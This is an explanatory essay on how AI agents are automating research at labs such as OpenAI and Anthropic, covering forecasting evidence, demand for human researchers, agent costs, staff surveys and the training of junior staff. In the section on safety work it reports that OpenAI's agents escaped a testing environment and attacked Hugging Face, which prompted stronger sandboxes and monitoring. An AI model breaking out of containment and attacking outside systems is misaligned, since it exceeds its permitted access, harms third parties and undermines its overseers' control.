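The most useful data would be a monthly record of how much computation a lab needs to reach the same results on a fixed set of tasks. The lab would also have to publish its research input, listing staff, agents and experiments separately. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing everything else combined would resolve 24%.

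A period in which a lab's compute stopped growing would be even more informative. If its software kept improving at an accelerating pace, the feedback loop wouldn't need more chips. If progress slowed, the earlier acceleration had probably depended on adding chips. Labs are unlikely to stop buying chips to test this, but supply problems might keep their compute from growing anyway.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much compute labs give to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, which would show how far managers trust AI's research taste. They also rank research abilities, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. How long AI takes to gain each ability might help predict when it will be able to set strategy. But strategy may be among the last abilities to appear, so clear evidence of full automation could come only shortly before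 it happens.

Full automation of AI research in 2027 would be stronger evidence about whose forecast is right than its absence would be. Kokotajlo gives it a little over a 50% chance. Suppose Erdil would give it 5% (an invented number). Full automation that year would then favour Kokotajlo's view by about ten to one, while its absence would favour Erdil's by only about two to one, since Kokotajlo already thinks it could take until 2028 or 2029.

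## What happens to the demand for human researchers?

Until AI systems can do all of AI research, labs will need people for the remaining tasks. How many people they need depends on two opposing effects. Agents replace people in the tasks they take over, which economists call the substitution effect. Under the scale effect, agents make research cheaper, so a lab may do more of it, and each extra project adds tasks that still need a person.

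### When does a lab need more people?

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work at $200 an hour, and a lab does 100 projects a year. Agents then take over 60 of the hours on each project, at $2,000 per project, which halves the cost of a project.

| | Before agents | Same budget | Budget up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a project | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total budget | $2 million | $2 million | $3 million |
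| Projects a year | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Hours of human work | 10,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |

On the same budget, the lab does twice as many projects but needs a fifth less human work, because some of the money now goes to agents. It would need as many people as before only if it did 2.5 times the original number of projects, which would take 25% more money.

Labour economics has a general rule for this. If wages stay the same and agents get 1% cheaper, the demand for human work changes by about

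a × (η − σ) percent

Here a is the share of research costs that goes to agents, η is the percentage by which a lab expands its research when research gets 1% cheaper, and σ measures how easily agents replace people. Demand for people rises if η is larger than σ.

The cost of experiments makes a rise in demand for human researchers less likely. If each project in the example also needs $30,000 worth of chips, agents cut its total cost only from $50,000 to $40,000. The same budget then pays for 125 projects, which take 5,000 hours of human work, half as much as before. The lab would have to double its budget to keep all its researchers busy.

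Budgets at AI labs are growing about that fast. OpenAI, for example, planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026. Labs also have a strong reason to expand their research, because a better model can win customers from competitors. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that more capable models make more work worth doing, and gives OpenAI's own researchers as an example. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells those models, but Anthropic's staff also report having more ideas than the company can pursue.

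Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000, with each employee managing a pyramid of agents. We can't infer from this whether a company that already has 1,000 people will dismiss 900 of them or do ten times as much work.

### Losing tasks and gaining value

A researcher can become more valuable when agents take over most of their work. Suppose someone spends 30 hours a week implementing an experiment and 10 hours choosing it and interpreting the result. If agents take over the implementation for $2,000 per experiment, the researcher can direct four experiments a week instead of one. If each experiment is worth $10,000 to the lab, the researcher's weekly contribution rises from $10,000 to $32,000 after subtracting the $8,000 spent on agents.

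An engineer who implements experiments well but can't choose them is in a much worse position. The lab can now get the same work for $2,000, so it has little reason to pay more.

Higher value leads to higher pay only if labs have to compete for people with good judgment. The outcome also depends on how many chips the lab has. If it has enough for only two experiments a week per researcher, the researcher contributes $16,000 and has half the week left over, so the lab could manage with half as many researchers, each worth more than before.

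Access to chips already matters a great deal to researchers. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas. Several senior staff left over the company's shift towards ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute.

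Labs may also leave fewer tasks to people by reorganising the work. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that companies have a strong incentive to make jobs less messy and easier to divide as long as AI, at its worst, does worse than people. A lab could build sequences of tasks that agents complete reliably, instead of waiting for agents that can handle today's jobs.

If agents learn to choose experiments as well as people do, extra projects will not need human researchers, so the scale effect will no longer protect them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still expects people to set the goals. But in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he imagines a whole research lab inside a data centre, with a handful of people doing work that once took a huge organisation. Those few people might be extremely well paid, and he worries about how much power they would have.

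### Does a researcher cost more than the agents?

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year. Because a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and the next 40% used at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260 a day, or about $815,000 a year, well above the median.

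The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of computer and information research scientists at about $141,000 in May 2024, less than a quarter of the cost of the median researcher's agent use. But leading AI companies pay far more. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, on top of salaries. So the median researcher probably still costs OpenAI more than their agents do. The heaviest users cost less than their agents, at least at list prices.

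List prices overstate what agents cost OpenAI because they include a profit margin. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At the same ratio, $600,000 of agents at list price would cost OpenAI about $90,000, and $5.75 million would cost about $840,000. The list price is a better guide when customers are waiting for capacity, since OpenAI could have sold them the same computing power.

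The amounts are also rising quickly. TechRadar gives September figures of $1,500 a day for the median researcher and $11,000 for the 90th percentile, so the heaviest users' spending doubled in a month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds similar growth in the recent data. This growth can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would take the median researcher's spending to almost $10 million a day.

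High spending also doesn't prove that the agents are worth the money. Researchers who don't pay for the agents they use have a reason to use them for anything that might help, even if the help is worth less than it costs.

Running time also grew quickly, from 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher per day in May to 5.7 in October, about as much as two agents running day and night. The October figure is per calendar day, according to Infobae, while the August figure of 3.1 was per day of human work. If people work five days a week, the October figure is equivalent to about 8 per day of human work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

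Tunguz, an investor, compares the August figure to paying for a second and third shift, which adds hours without making any hour more productive. The figure doesn't mean that agents do the work of eight extra people per researcher.

### What would researchers give up to keep their agents?

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute.

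The survey measures what agents are worth in total, while hiring depends on what one more person would add, so the answer doesn't show that OpenAI could do without 40% of its researchers. Suppose a team of ten produces ten units of research without agents, and agents double what each person produces. Five people with agents then produce as much as ten without, so the team should be willing to give up as many as five people to keep its agents. But each new colleague now adds two units instead of one, so the team has more reason to hire than before.

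By the same arithmetic, giving up 40% of a team makes sense if agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. That is far below the 12x that staff at Anthropic reported, which would justify giving up 11 people out of 12. OpenAI's researchers may get less out of their agents than Anthropic's do. They may also value colleagues for things that agents can't supply, or dislike trading them away. Still, the answer is another reason to doubt that 12x applies to all of a researcher's work.

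The two answers also suggest how researchers value colleagues relative to compute. If losing 40% of the people is as bad as losing 30% of the compute, and research output is labour^b × compute^(1−b), then b is about 0.41. That gives compute somewhat more weight than Redwood Research's guess of b = 0.55. Under this formula, agents would increase the team's output by only 23%. These numbers are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

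The question was hypothetical, and respondents were giving up their colleagues' jobs, not their own. It also covered only three months. A team could postpone hiring, training and long-term projects for that long without much harm, but not for years. Losing agents suddenly would also hurt more than never having had them, because researchers now organise their work around them.

In another internal poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer who used a model from 2024. Although the sample is small, the share among all researchers would probably be above 80% if these 28 were typical.

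But a lab never has to make that choice, since a new engineer could use the newest model too. The poll also compared one person with a model that researchers can run as many copies of as they want. It shows that researchers find the model more useful than a human assistant with old tools. To learn about hiring, OpenAI would have to ask how much one more engineer with current tools would add to a team that already has those tools.

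### More safety work

Agents also create work for people. OpenAI found that documented work on safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, rose by 77% from January to September 2026. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. OpenAI hired people for this work, and existing researchers moved into it.

The growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reports. People had to strengthen the research environments and extend the monitoring before OpenAI could resume all of its training.

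This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory that new tasks for people appear as machines take over old ones. But only new hires add to the total number of researchers, because someone who moves from another team either leaves a gap there or had less to do there. Some of the increase may also be temporary, since repairs after an incident eventually end. Safety researchers use agents too, so a given amount of safety work could need fewer people.

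A smaller example is the OpenAI team that stopped holding office hours for failing experiments after agents took over the work. According to OpenAI, the team did this to concentrate on improving its systems, so its members still had useful work to do.

### Are labs still competing for researchers?

In early 2026, AI labs were competing for researchers. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model and has since left the company, called pay in the industry "pretty crazy these days" in an interview covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. OpenAI had also reportedly stopped making new employees wait to own their shares, probably to attract people whom other labs wanted.

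Tworek thinks high pay has a downside for research, because people with so much to lose avoid risky ideas. If so, agents could make the problem worse by raising the pay of the people who choose which ideas to pursue.

This evidence is from January, before most of the growth in agent use, so it can't show how labs responded to the agents of late 2026. It also concerns some of the most sought-after people in the field. They can be highly paid even while there are fewer jobs for everyone else, as we would expect if agents replace routine work and make good judgment more valuable.

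Staff numbers broken down by experience would show whether this is happening. The staff records that Anthropic shared with METR might also show whether progress now depends on fewer people, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence.

### From writing to reviewing

Researchers who keep their jobs do different work. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Pachocki used to type every line by hand and didn't use autocomplete until about 2025. By March 2026, Pachocki was letting AI spend a weekend coding experiments that would once have taken a week, but not design complex systems.

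Once Claude writes code as well as Anthropic's staff do, the company expects them to stop writing code and only review Claude's. Many employees, though not all, think Claude has roughly reached that point.

Reviewing takes skill, because an agent's work can look finished when it isn't. Some OpenAI researchers have complained of "AI slop" that they have to check closely before using it at larger scale. A reviewer has to notice when a comparison is unfair or a result is too good to be true, often without seeing how the agent got there. People have mostly learned to do this by making such mistakes themselves.

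### How will new researchers learn judgment?

New staff at Anthropic usually start with tasks that someone else has specified. Agents are best at these tasks, so they are taking over the work that beginners used to learn from. A junior researcher who spends three days working out why a loss curve looks odd learns which results to distrust. If an agent finds the cause in ten minutes, the lab saves three days but the researcher may learn very little.

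People already often compare AI to junior staff. OpenAI calls its milestone a "research intern". One Anthropic employee said they would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had brought them the results Claude produced in a day or two with little help.

Labs may also become less willing to pay to train junior researchers. Suppose a beginner costs $300,000 a year and does routine work worth $250,000. The lab is paying $50,000 a year to train a future senior researcher. If agents can do the same routine work for $50,000, training that person costs the lab $250,000 a year. The investment could still pay off, but a competitor can hire the researcher once they are trained. Every lab would therefore prefer that others train beginners, and in a few years all of them could be short of people with good judgment.

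Agents could also help beginners learn faster. Someone who can run ten small experiments a week instead of one finds out ten times as often whether a guess was right. Beginners would probably learn more if they had to predict each result before seeing it and explain it afterwards, instead of only passing on the agent's summary. No study has yet compared these ways of training researchers inside a leading lab, so it isn't clear whether faster feedback makes up for doing less of the work by hand.

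Beginners also learn from colleagues, and staff now ask each other for help less often. An Anthropic employee said work used to depend on small favours, such as getting someone's script to run, which left people slightly indebted to each other. Claude is faster and leaves no one indebted, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said they can't help thinking that "nothing I do matters" on days when everything works, and realise they no longer know what they have been doing on days when everything breaks.

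Anthropic chose these quotations, so they don't show how many of its staff feel the same way. But the second employee's problem affects more than morale, because a lab that keeps people to supervise its agents needs them to understand the work well enough to step in when the agents fail.
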